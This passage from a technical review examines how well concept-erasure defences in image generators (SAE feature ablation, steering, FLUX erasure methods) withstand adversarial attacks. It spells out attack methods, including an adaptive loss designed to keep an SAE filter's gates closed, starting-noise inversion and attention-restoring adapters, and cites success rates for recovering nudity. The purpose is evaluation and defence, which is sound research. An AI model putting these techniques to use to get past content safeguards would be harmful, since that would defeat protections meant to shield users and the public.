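A record of active features wouldn't be enough on its own, because a feature can be active without helping to draw the object. Closing the routes tests whether they help produce the object, but the test needs a control. Optimised prompts can be fragile, and almost any change to the activations might break them. Closing a route should therefore remove the object more often than a random change of the same size does. The researchers would also have to run the attack again after closing a route, since a new search could find a prompt that uses another one.

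## Whether the published attacks are strong enough

UnlearnDiffAtk got the model to generate nudity despite SAeUron's block on only 2 of 143 prompts. This low success rate could mean that almost nothing gets past the block, or that the attack is bad at finding what does. The uncertainty matters most for nudity and styles, where the attack mostly failed. On objects, the attack appeared to succeed so often that a better one could only make SAeUron's result worse, though some of those successes may have been classifier guesses.

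The same attack can appear much weaker when different researchers run it. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran P4D with its public or default settings against ESD and brought back erased concepts in 6.88% of attempts. Chin and colleagues, who developed P4D, used one version of it to get nudity past ESD on 50.65% of prompts. Only one of Li and colleagues' six concepts was nudity, which probably explains part of the gap, but a defence tested only against the weaker set-up would have looked far more robust. Similarly, according to the documentation of Eval-Learn, a library for comparing erasure methods, hand-written prompts usually lower the attack success rate, and "this is not evidence of better erasure".

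### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem earlier. They look for adversarial examples, which are pictures that the classifier labels wrongly after changes too slight for people to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by following gradients, so a defence can score well just by making its gradients useless. This effect, known as gradient masking, hides the weakness from the search without removing it.

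Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. Some defences contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. They ran that step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

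Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences, most of which their developers had already tested with attacks meant to be adaptive. They concluded that no standard attack works for every defence, so an evaluator has to work out what a particular defence depends on and aim the attack at that.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. One is that attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients beat attacks that do. Safe Latent Diffusion showed something close to this, because P4D found more working prompts when the defence was switched off during the search. SAeUron doesn't show this sign on objects, where Ring-A-Bell did far less damage than UnlearnDiffAtk. Another sign is that random search finds failures that gradient search misses, but nobody has published that comparison for an SAE method.

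### What the gate and TopK do to the gradient

SAeUron's gate makes the output jump, but it doesn't remove the gradient. The invented horse feature A from earlier has a threshold of 0.30, an average of 0.50 on horse pictures and a multiplier of −20. SAeUron turns a strength z above the threshold into −10z and leaves a strength below it unchanged.

Suppose an attacker wants A to contribute as much as possible to the picture. From a strength of 0.90, following the gradient lowers A, as it should, and raises its contribution from −9.0 towards −3.0 at the threshold. But the gradient doesn't reflect the jump from −3.0 to +0.30 when A crosses the threshold. Just below the threshold, following the gradient raises A again and can push it back over. The search may therefore hover around the threshold instead of settling safely below it.

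TopK also keeps a feature outside the top 32 at zero when the activation changes slightly, so the gradient does not show when the feature is close to entering the top 32 and opening the gate.

Both effects are milder than the masking that Athalye and colleagues found in many classifier defences. Where every gate is closed, SAeUron passes the activation on unchanged, so the gradient is the same as in the unprotected generator. The loss also combines 256 grid positions, which smooths out some of the jumps because the positions cross their thresholds at different moments.

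PER masks gradients more strongly. It overwrites the marked activations, so the gradient there is zero, and it chooses replacements at random, which adds noise to the attacker's search. An attacker could reduce this noise by averaging over several draws, but Cassano and colleagues don't mention doing so. The attack still often succeeded against PER. If masking hindered it, PER's true robustness is even lower than measured.

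### What the papers report about the gradients

Cywiński and Deja and Cassano and colleagues describe optimising the adversarial tokens for their tests, which points to new searches rather than prompts reused from another model. Neither paper states whether the gradients passed through the SAE, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **The SAE was on and the gradients passed through it.** The attack then had everything except information about the jumps.
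- **The SAE was on, but the code didn't record gradients inside it.** Programmers often switch off gradient recording in parts they only use to generate images. The attack would then see the defended output but could lose the gradient through that block, leaving only the routes that bypass it.
- **The SAE was off during the search and on for the test.** The attack would then be a transfer from the unprotected generator. It could still work, but it would have no reason to avoid the ablated features.

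The nudity rate of 1.40% is good evidence of robustness in the first case, weaker evidence in the second and the weakest in the third. One sentence in a paper would make clear which case applies.

Independent benchmarks don't yet fill the gap. Eval-Learn includes both SAeUron and Concept Steerers, but its attack metrics use I2P, P4D, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, not UnlearnDiffAtk. Its version of SAeUron also selects features differently from the original. According to the library's documentation, for any concept other than nudity it generates 20 images, records the features at the tenth denoising step and picks those with the highest average strength. Unlike Cywiński and Deja's score, this rule can favour features that respond to almost everything. A poor result in Eval-Learn could therefore be due to the choice of features, and a good result wouldn't confirm that the published method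 works.

### An adaptive test

An attack designed for SAeUron could avoid the jumps altogether. If no selected feature exceeds its threshold at any position or step, SAeUron changes nothing, and the protected generator draws the same picture as the unprotected one. The attacker can therefore search on the unprotected generator for a prompt that produces the concept and add a penalty for using the selected features:

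minimise over c′: E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c′)‖² + λ Σ max(0, vᵢ − μᵢ + m)²

The first term is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss, computed without the SAE. In the second term, vᵢ is the encoder's raw value for selected feature i before TopK, μᵢ is its threshold, m is a small safety margin and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over all selected features and positions. The raw value is a linear function of the activation, so its gradient is exact. Keeping it below the threshold also ensures that the gate stays closed, because TopK either leaves a value unchanged or sets it to zero.

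The same attack would also apply to SAEmnesia, SAEParate and PER, which all use this gate. It could still fail, because SAeUron also processes the half of the computation that doesn't use the prompt, and the attacker can influence that half only through the partly finished picture. If a horse appears in the picture, the horse features may exceed their thresholds in that half whatever the prompt was. Such a failure would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a failure of the standard attack.

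The attacker may also do better by accepting some open gates. For this, the search needs a smooth version of the gate:

g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − μ) / T))

z′ = z + g(z) · (γ μ_c − 1) · z

Here μ is the threshold, μ_c is the feature's average on pictures with the concept, and T controls the smoothness. With T = 0.05, feature A would contribute −1.79 at a strength of 0.32, −0.96 at 0.28 and +0.08 at 0.10. By following this gradient, the attacker moves the feature's strength from above the threshold to a safe distance below it. They use the smooth gate only to compute gradients, lower T as the search goes on, and test every candidate with the real gate.

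A strong test also needs more than 40 iterations from one starting point. UnlearnDiffAtk took about 26 minutes per harmful-content prompt, and SAeUron adds only 1.92% to the generation time. If the attack time grew in proportion to the number of iterations, 400 iterations on all 143 nudity prompts would take about 26 days on one graphics card, or less than three days on ten. An evaluator could start with a random sample of the prompts and check whether the success rate is still rising when the search stops. If it is, the published rate depends on the iteration limit as much as on the defence.

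### Damaged images that pass as erasure

A defence can also score well by spoiling the picture, since a grey rectangle counts as a perfect erasure under both UA and ASR.

Cassano and colleagues measured how far the SAE methods push activations from their normal range. They generated one image for each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, with and without the intervention, and recorded the activations at the positions where the SAE detected the object. The table's first two columns use each method's median multiplier, although the methods tune the multiplier for each object. To count damaged images, they used a vision-language model to look for large blobs that break with the surrounding style, mostly uniform pictures, and faint silhouettes on a flat background. It flagged 2% of the unmodified generator's 1,020 images.

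The last column combines their artifact rates with their UA figures to give the possible range for the share of images that are both undamaged and free of the object. The share is lowest if every damaged image counted as an erasure, and highest if every undamaged image did.

| Method | Values outside the normal range | Lengths outside the normal range | Images with artifacts | Undamaged and erased |
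|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 30.2% to 43.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 44.9% to 50.2% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% to 56.9% |
| PER on SAeUron | Not given | Not given | 16.3% | 69.1% to 83.7% |
| PER on SAEmnesia | Not given | Not given | 15.5% | 75.9% to 84.5% |
| PER on G-SAE | Not given | Not given | 22.5% | 71.5% to 77.5% |

SAeUron's unlearning accuracy of 87.16% on ordinary prompts counts many damaged images as successes. At most 43% of its images were undamaged and had the object removed. SAEmnesia's 94.65% similarly falls to about half. However, the link between abnormal activation lengths and image damage is weaker than Cassano and colleagues suggest. G-SAE pushed almost every activation outside the normal range of lengths but still had the lowest artifact rate of the three steering methods.

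The automated judge missed much of the damage that people saw in SAEmnesia's pictures and raised some false alarms. In the same 150-image sample, the 18 raters, who agreed fairly well with each other, found artifacts in 10.0% of PER's pictures and none of the unmodified generator's. The judge flagged 14.0% of PER's and 10.0% of the unmodified generator's. In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with PER's and preferred PER's in 885 of 1,183 judgments and SAEmnesia's in 42. They called both pictures bad in another 231, so replacing patches doesn't always solve the problem.

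For nudity, the artifact rate was 98% with SAEmnesia's single feature, and PER lowered it to 39.7%. The counts of exposed body parts are therefore low partly because a detector could hardly have found anything in some of the pictures.

How much spoiled images matter depends on the claim being tested. An operator who promises not to show nudity keeps that promise if an attacker gets a grey blob. The damage also seems mostly limited to images where the gate opens, since SAeUron's score on COCO captions is close to normal. But spoiled images are poor evidence that ablation removes one concept and leaves the rest intact. They also make robustness hard to compare, because a stronger multiplier can lower the ASR just by ruining more images. None of the SAE ablation papers gives an artifact rate for images generated under attack.

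The PER results suggest that damage isn't the main reason the methods are robust on objects. PER removed most of the artifacts on ordinary prompts, yet its UA after the attack was only slightly lower than that of the original methods. Nobody has made this comparison for nudity under attack, where it would be more informative.

In Li and colleagues' own run on Stable Diffusion v1.4, SAeUron erased all six concepts in 100% of images, the best result among 16 methods. But the average image-text match on COCO captions fell from 25.75 to 14.07, and erasing Van Gogh's style also removed five unrelated objects from every image. Cywiński and Deja report a drop of only about 1% on COCO captions when erasing nudity, so Li and colleagues probably used unsuitable settings or a faulty set-up. Readers could not have detected the problem from the erasure score alone. If Li and colleagues had attacked this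 version, it would probably have ranked as the most robust method.

### A new seed

The simplest input that most tests leave out is a different seed, the number that determines the starting noise. A user can get one by asking for another picture. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested 200 nudity prompts, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 others. The last column gives the share of new images that contained nudity, counting only the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed.

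| Method | Failures with one seed | Failures over 20 seeds | Nudity after a clean first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The average failure rate hardly depends on the number of seeds, so a test with one seed estimates it reasonably well. But one clean image is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. If every prompt that had passed had ESD's 7% failure rate on each new image, independently of the others, 77% of those prompts would produce nudity at least once in 20 tries. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts fail much more often than others.

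SAFREE is the only run-time defence in this comparison. SAeUron's rate before the attack is much lower, at 0.00%, but if that figure comes from one image for each of 143 prompts, the true rate could still be about 2% per image. At that rate, SAeUron would fail at least once in 20 tries on about a third of the prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk generated more images for each prompt, but if it kept the starting noise fixed, those images reveal little about other seeds.

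*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reduces the problem by concentrating fine-tuning on the starting noise that still produces the concept. For ESD, this lowered the rate at which the concept appeared after a clean first result from 7% to 2%. Feature ablation doesn't fine-tune the generator, but an operator could apply the same idea by using the seeds that still produce nudity to choose features and multipliers.

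### Chosen starting noise and image prompts

An attacker can also construct the starting noise by inversion, which runs the generation process approximately backwards, from a picture of the concept to noise that would produce it. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) used this to recover concepts from erased models, and M-ErasureBench also tests inverted noise. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, noise found this way can be about as probable as ordinary noise, so an operator could not easily screen for it.

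Li and colleagues add an optimisation step in their attack, IVO (initial latent variable optimization). It keeps the prompt fixed and works as follows:

1. Invert five reference pictures of the concept with the original generator.
2. Adjust each resulting noise grid five times, so that the erased model's prediction moves closer to the original model's prediction for the same prompt. A second term keeps it close to the original model's prediction without a prompt, which preserves the content already in the noise.
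3. Generate an image before the first adjustment and after each one, 30 in all, and keep the best image that contains the concept.

Li and colleagues compared IVO with UnlearnDiffAtk and with RECALL, which optimises an image prompt. The rates are averages over six concepts, with 80 prompts each. CeFlune is their own erasure method.

| Defence | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 89.47% | 90.83% | 86.46% |
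| ESD | 58.11% | 85.63% | 94.17% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.65% | 62.08% | 57.50% |
| STEREO | 24.84% | 50.21% | 59.58% |
| CeFlune | 26.59% | 45.00% | 43.54% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well, but both failed at least twice as often when the attacker changed the image input or the starting noise. Robustness to prompts evidently doesn't carry over to other inputs, so SAeUron's result on nudity prompts can't replace a test with images or noise.

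IVO's success rates need a control, because keeping the best of 30 images raises any attack's success rate. Without an attack, ESD still let through between 0% and 31.5% of images, depending on the concept. If those failures were independent and spread evenly over the prompts, generating 30 ordinary images per prompt would produce at least one success on about 79% of prompts. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison. In a separate set of runs, they found that starting from random noise instead of the reference pictures, with the same optimisation, lowered IVO's success on ESD from 95.42% to 60.83%, so the pictures clearly help. The pictures may also supply part of the concept, an objection that also applies to learned tokens.

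Neither Li and colleagues nor *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* attacked SAE ablation or plain activation steering with these inputs, and no published result of that kind has been found. The closest evidence comes from a variant of CeFlune that leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the outputs of selected layers with those the original generator produces for an empty prompt. This run-time intervention on activations resembles ActErase. IVO got past it 83.96% of the time, even though the intervention had lowered the image-text match to 17.45. The defence was already weak without an attack, with 16.67% of images showing the concept. AdaVD, another run-time method, also did badly under Moon and colleagues' noise-based probing.

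SAeUron might do better because it checks the whole image at every step, whatever the input. But Cywiński and Deja trained its SAE on activations from ordinary generation. Inverted noise or an uploaded image could produce activations that the SAE represents poorly.

These inputs are not equally available to outsiders. Anyone can try a new seed, and many services accept pictures for editing. A service would rarely accept a complete grid of starting noise, so IVO is mainly useful for audits. But if a service lets users set the seed, an attacker with a local copy of the system could try thousands of seeds offline and submit only the ones that work.

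### What a convincing test would report

Some of the necessary reporting already exists for other kinds of erasure. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, give the success rate before and after UnlearnDiffAtk together with the average attack time, since a longer time means that the attack needed more iterations. For feature ablation and steering, a convincing test would report:

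- whether the defence was on during the search, and whether gradients passed through it
- the result of an attack designed for that defence, next to the standard one
- how the success rate grows with iterations and restarts
- the success rate of the same prompts without the defence, and of random tokens with the same number of tries
- how often each successful input works again with 20 new seeds, with people checking a sample of the images
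- the share of images that are both undamaged and free of the concept, on ordinary and attacked prompts, with one setting for both
- results for learned embeddings, uploaded pictures and chosen starting noise, or a statement that the service accepts none of them
- the number of prompts and a confidence interval for every rate

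## Few-step models, diffusion transformers and other generators

Almost all the attack results on feature ablation and activation steering come from Stable Diffusion 1.x, whose U-Net usually takes about 50 denoising steps per image. In the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most erasure research uses these models, which makes comparisons fair. But many newer generators need only a few steps or replace the U-Net with a transformer. Both changes affect where an intervention can act and how an attacker can search for adversarial prompts.

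### SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo still has a U-Net, so an SAE fits into it in much the same way. In the PER paper, Cassano and colleagues used an SAE that other researchers had trained on this model without concept labels. Steering away from an object's feature gave an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 13.92%, and PER with the same SAE reached 14.41%. With either method, the classifier still recognised the erased object in about 86% of the images, even without an attack.

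Even these low figures may overstate the erasure, because the classifier also misses objects that the intervention should leave alone. The table compares the two failure rates.

| Generator and method | Target not recognised (UA) | Other objects not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, unsupervised SAE | 13.92% | 14.45% |
| SDXL Turbo, PER on the same SAE | 14.41% | 13.94% |
| SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia | 63.63% | 54.85% |
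| Stable Diffusion v1.5, SAeUron | 87.16% | 14.43% |

With the unsupervised SAE, the classifier missed the target about as often as it missed everything else, so there is no sign that the intervention removed the target selectively. Steering did affect the images, leaving artifacts in 61% of them. SAEmnesia's labelled training raised UA a great deal, but the classifier then also missed more than half of the other objects.

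Cassano and colleagues call the SAEmnesia result preliminary because the classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion v1.5 images and may misclassify SDXL Turbo's. For the unmodified generator, they list exactly 0% unlearning accuracy (UA) and 100% accuracy on other objects, which look assumed rather than measured. Measuring the classifiers' errors on the unmodified generator's images would show how much of each failure rate comes from the classifiers.

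The small number of steps may partly explain the weak erasure. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, SAE features locate objects poorly in the early steps, but SAeUron can still act on the object in dozens of later steps. A generator that finishes in one or a few steps has few or no later steps to act on. The erasure may also be weak because the SAE, trained without labels for these 20 objects, has no suitable feature for some of them.

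In *Concept Acupuncturist*, by contrast, SAeUron erased concepts well on SDXL Turbo under ordinary prompts. The two tests used different setups, so SAE erasure may be possible on this generator with the right features and settings. Cassano and colleagues ran their own attacks only on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

Fewer steps should also reduce the compute that attacks need. With a one-step generator, the attacker can compute the gradient of the finished picture and search directly for a prompt that puts the object in it, instead of relying on single-step noise estimates as UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D do.

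### How FLUX combines text and image

FLUX is a family of openly released generators that use a transformer and predict a velocity instead of noise. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes its architecture and explains why older erasure and attack methods don't transfer to it directly.

Stable Diffusion has separate cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the picture. FLUX instead joins the text tokens and the image patches into one sequence and computes attention over all of it. For an image patch p, the output of an attention layer is

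o_p = Σᵢ w_pi vᵢ + Σⱼ w_pj vⱼ

where i runs over the text tokens, j runs over the image patches, v is the vector each contributes, and the weights w add up to 1 across both sums. The first sum does the job of cross-attention, but it has no layer of its own to hook.

An operator could compute the first sum separately and steer it, as CASteer does with cross-attention outputs. In Stable Diffusion, the encoded prompt stays the same throughout the denoiser, but in FLUX the text tokens also attend to the image patches, so they change from block to block and can carry information about the image being generated. Removing a concept from the image patches after one block may therefore leave a copy in the text tokens, which the next block can add back to the patches.

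FLUX has 19 dual-stream blocks, which process text and image with separate weights before joining them for attention, followed by 38 single-stream blocks. An SAE after one block would leave the other 56 unmodified. The prompt also influences the image through a vector that summarises it and adjusts the processing in the blocks. This second route probably matters less, since Jiang and colleagues found that optimising the vector had a negligible effect on the image.

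Changing the text encoder affects interventions that act on the prompt. Stable Diffusion v1 uses CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, while FLUX takes most of its detailed text information from T5, trained on text alone. Jiang and colleagues computed Ring-A-Bell's concept vector for nudity in both encoders and looked up the nearest words in each vocabulary. CLIP returned words such as "naked" and "topless", while T5 returned "matter", "taking" and "according".

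They conclude that T5 doesn't represent the concept at the level of words. The test is weaker than it looks, because it compares the average of whole encoded prompts with single vocabulary entries. T5 could still have a usable direction for nudity that lies far from any single word. But an operator would have to train a new SAE for T5 and couldn't assume the CLIP results would hold.

### Restoring concepts through attention

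Jiang and colleagues developed ReFlux, an attack on FLUX models whose weights have been changed to erase a concept. They found that the erasure methods they examined all reduce attention to the concept's tokens, so they designed ReFlux to raise it again. ReFlux trains a 3.57 MB adapter that changes how the 19 dual-stream blocks compute attention for text tokens. The attacker therefore needs the model's weights and the ability to modify them, which is much more access than a prompt attack requires.

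Simply maximising attention to the concept's tokens makes training unstable. Attention weights come from a softmax, so a token's weight p can approach 1 only if its raw score grows without limit. With one target token, the gradient with respect to that score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The optimiser keeps pushing the scores up while the gradient fades, and the pictures fall apart. ReFlux uses three losses to avoid this:

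- The attention loss rewards attention to the concept's tokens but penalises large values and rewards attention that stays spread out.
- The velocity loss pulls the model's prediction towards v(x) + η [v(x, c) − v(x, ∅)], where v is the prediction without the adapter, c is the concept, ∅ is an empty prompt and η is 3. This exaggerates whatever effect the concept's name still has.
- The consistency loss keeps predictions for a few reference pictures close to what they were, which protects the rest of the scene.

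Training the adapter takes 200 steps per concept, after which it works with any prompt. The table gives the share of 109 I2P prompts that produced nudity on FLUX.1 [dev]. Reason2Attack uses a language model to write the adversarial prompts.

| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.04% | 40.36% | 67.88% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
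| ConceptPrune | 10.09% | 11.92% | 40.36% | 64.22% | 72.47% |
| ESD, stronger setting | 14.67% | 18.34% | 56.88% | 70.64% | 89.91% |
| EraseAnything | 29.35% | 29.35% | 71.55% | 82.57% | 88.99% |
| MACE | 30.27% | 32.11% | 60.55% | 79.81% | 85.32% |
| AC | 32.11% | 27.50% | 73.39% | 85.32% | 87.16% |
| EAP | 44.04% | 35.77% | 69.72% | 98.16% | 99.08% |

ReFlux defeats all six methods on nudity, though several blocked little of it even without the attack. With EAP, for example, the generator produced as much nudity as it did unmodified. Only EraseAnything was designed for FLUX, so Jiang and colleagues had to adapt the others.

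Their claim that prompt attacks perform poorly on FLUX holds for Ring-A-Bell, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64% to 98% of prompts. With EAP, its success rate was within one percentage point of ReFlux's. Part of UnlearnDiffAtk's success comes from eliciting nudity that the original prompts would not have produced, since it also raised the unmodified generator's rate from 44% to 100%. Reason2Attack is the most relevant to a hosted service because its prompts are ordinary text. It succeeded on 40% to 73% of prompts, though Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description.

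ConceptPrune is the closest of these methods to feature ablation. It finds feed-forward neurons that respond to the concept and switches them off permanently. It was the most resistant method, or close to it, against every attack in the table, perhaps because ReFlux changes attention and leaves those neurons off. Nudity still returned on 72% of prompts, so the rest of the network could produce it without those neurons.

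Styles were harder to restore. With ReFlux's attack, a classifier choosing among 129 styles ranked Van Gogh first for 4% of images from the model edited with ESD and 20% from the one edited with AC. For Picasso, the rates were 30% with ESD and 68% with AC.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ReFlux strengthened attention in each dual-stream block of a model treated with EraseAnything. For nudity, attention increased mainly in the first few blocks and the last. For Van Gogh's style, it increased mainly in the middle and late blocks, and for "soccer" it increased fairly evenly across all blocks. An operator ablating features in FLUX would probably need to target different blocks for different concepts, and several blocks for some concepts. The measurement covers only the blocks where the adapter acts, so the 38 single-stream blocks could matter too.

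ReFlux is of little direct use against a run-time block, because an attacker who has the weights can usually remove the block. The exception is a service that runs the block itself but lets customers load their own adapters. A customer could train an adapter to produce the concept through activations the block doesn't detect.

*Concept Score Relearning* later reported much lower success rates for the same attacks. Across six erased FLUX models, ReFlux produced nudity on 1% to 23% of prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 0% to 24%. The paper counts only explicit nudity, which explains part of the difference. The FLUX version of UnlearnDiffAtk also seems to have worked badly, since it scored 0.00% against ESD, below the 3.51% without any attack. The paper's own attack retrains the erased model to bring its predictions closer to the original model's. With the same loss on both architectures, its success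 rate averaged 50.47% on FLUX and 40.29% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, so switching to a transformer did not make weight-based erasure harder to reverse.

### Prompt attacks on flow-matching models

Two more papers test defences on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version built for few-step generation. Both run it with 12 steps. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) fine-tunes the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding pictures that a classifier labels safe and that match a harmless version of the prompt. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve models, each trained to erase one concept, into a single adapter.

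Both papers report an "attack success rate" for nudity relative to the unmodified generator. On I2P, for example, the generator produced 602 exposed body parts unmodified and 53 with FlowErase-RL, which gives the reported 8.80%. These percentages therefore can't be compared with those for ReFlux. The Ring-A-Bell column averages three prompt lengths.

| Method | I2P, unoptimised | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
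|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.60% | 30.49% | 48.92% | 37.43% | 71.31% |
| EraseAnything | 59.80% | 24.72% | 17.91% | 20.47% | 87.14% |
| DVE | 33.39% | 37.01% | 26.96% | 11.69% | 32.79% |
| FlowErase-RL | 8.80% | 2.51% | 11.74% | 9.65% | 4.91% |
| FlowErase-OPD | 10.96% | 0.88% | 7.97% | 4.39% | 2.46% |

The attacks were probably weak. Against ESD and EraseAnything, ordinary I2P prompts produced more nudity than three of the four attacks. This would make sense if the attack prompts came from earlier searches on Stable Diffusion, which has a different text encoder. Most of the UnlearnDiffAtk figures also fit a fixed total of 122 exposed body parts, which suggests that every method was tested on the same prompts. FlowErase-RL and FlowErase-OPD clearly suppress more nudity than the other methods, but the table doesn't show how well they would resist prompts optimised on FLUX itself.

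Neither paper includes an SAE method or a method that steers internal activations. DVE comes closest because it works at run time and needs no training. It compares the flow for the unwanted concept with the flow for a harmless one and projects out the difference, so it most likely corrects the predicted velocity rather than activations inside the network. It removed about two thirds of the exposed body parts on ordinary prompts, and the results were similar under most attacks. A run-time projection can therefore have a real effect on FLUX, but DVE was much less thorough than FlowErase-RL.

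Erasing several concepts at once can weaken a defence. When *FlowErase-OPD* used FlowErase-RL to erase all twelve concepts together, its rate on the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts rose from 4.91% to 45.90%. An operator who plans to block many concepts should test them together. With SAE methods, erasing one concept might interfere less with erasing another if each has its own features, but the attack tests of these methods cover one concept at a time.

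### Autoregressive and video generators

An autoregressive image generator builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, predicting new ones from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. *FlowErase-RL* cites a 2025 concept erasure method by Zhong and colleagues for visual autoregressive models. The attack tests of SAeUron, SAEmnesia, PER and ActErase use Stable Diffusion 1.x, so they give no direct evidence about autoregressive generators.

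An attacker would need a different loss, because there is no noise estimate to match. For a model that predicts one token at a time, the natural choice is the probability of a target picture with tokens x₁ to x_n:

minimise over c′: −Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, c′)

The attacker can compute this probability exactly, usually in one pass through the network, so the search could take less computation than on a diffusion model. An attacker who can supply the first part of a picture could also test whether the model completes the erased concept, much as partial diffusion does with a noisy picture.

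A video generator has to block the concept in every frame. If each of 100 frames had an independent 0.1% chance of showing the concept, about 10% of videos would show it in at least one frame. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a test that checks one frame per video could miss brief failures. In models where frames exchange information through attention, a frame where the gate doesn't trigger the local intervention could also pass the concept to the next frame.

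### Attaching a block and withstanding an attack

Cassano and colleagues call their method, SAEmnesia, "architecture-agnostic", provided that someone can find the layers that encode the concept, though they note that models such as FLUX may require changes to the method. The "architecture-agnostic" claim is reasonable if it means that an operator can attach an SAE to almost any generator, because an SAE needs only activation vectors to train on. But attaching an SAE does not guarantee that it can remove a concept. In SDXL Turbo, the SAE fitted and its features changed the images, but the objects mostly remained.

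The FlowErase papers claim the opposite. Both list SAeUron among the methods that don't carry over well to FLUX, but neither tests it there. They also leave out ActErase, although its developers overlap with the FlowErase team and FLUX has the feed-forward layers that ActErase modifies. Sun and colleagues ran all their ActErase experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Moon and colleagues report that CASE also works on SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev], but they tested it against attacks only on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

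An attack test on FLUX would first have to show that the intervention erases anything. Researchers could disable the joint blocks one at a time to find which ones matter for a concept, then train SAEs on both the text tokens and the image patches in those blocks. They should continue only if the target disappears much more often than other content does. The attack should then use gradients from FLUX and its own text encoders, with the SAEs switched on. Jiang and colleagues report that optimising one prompt on FLUX takes more than 20 minutes, so their 109 nudity prompts would take at least a day and a half on one graphics card.
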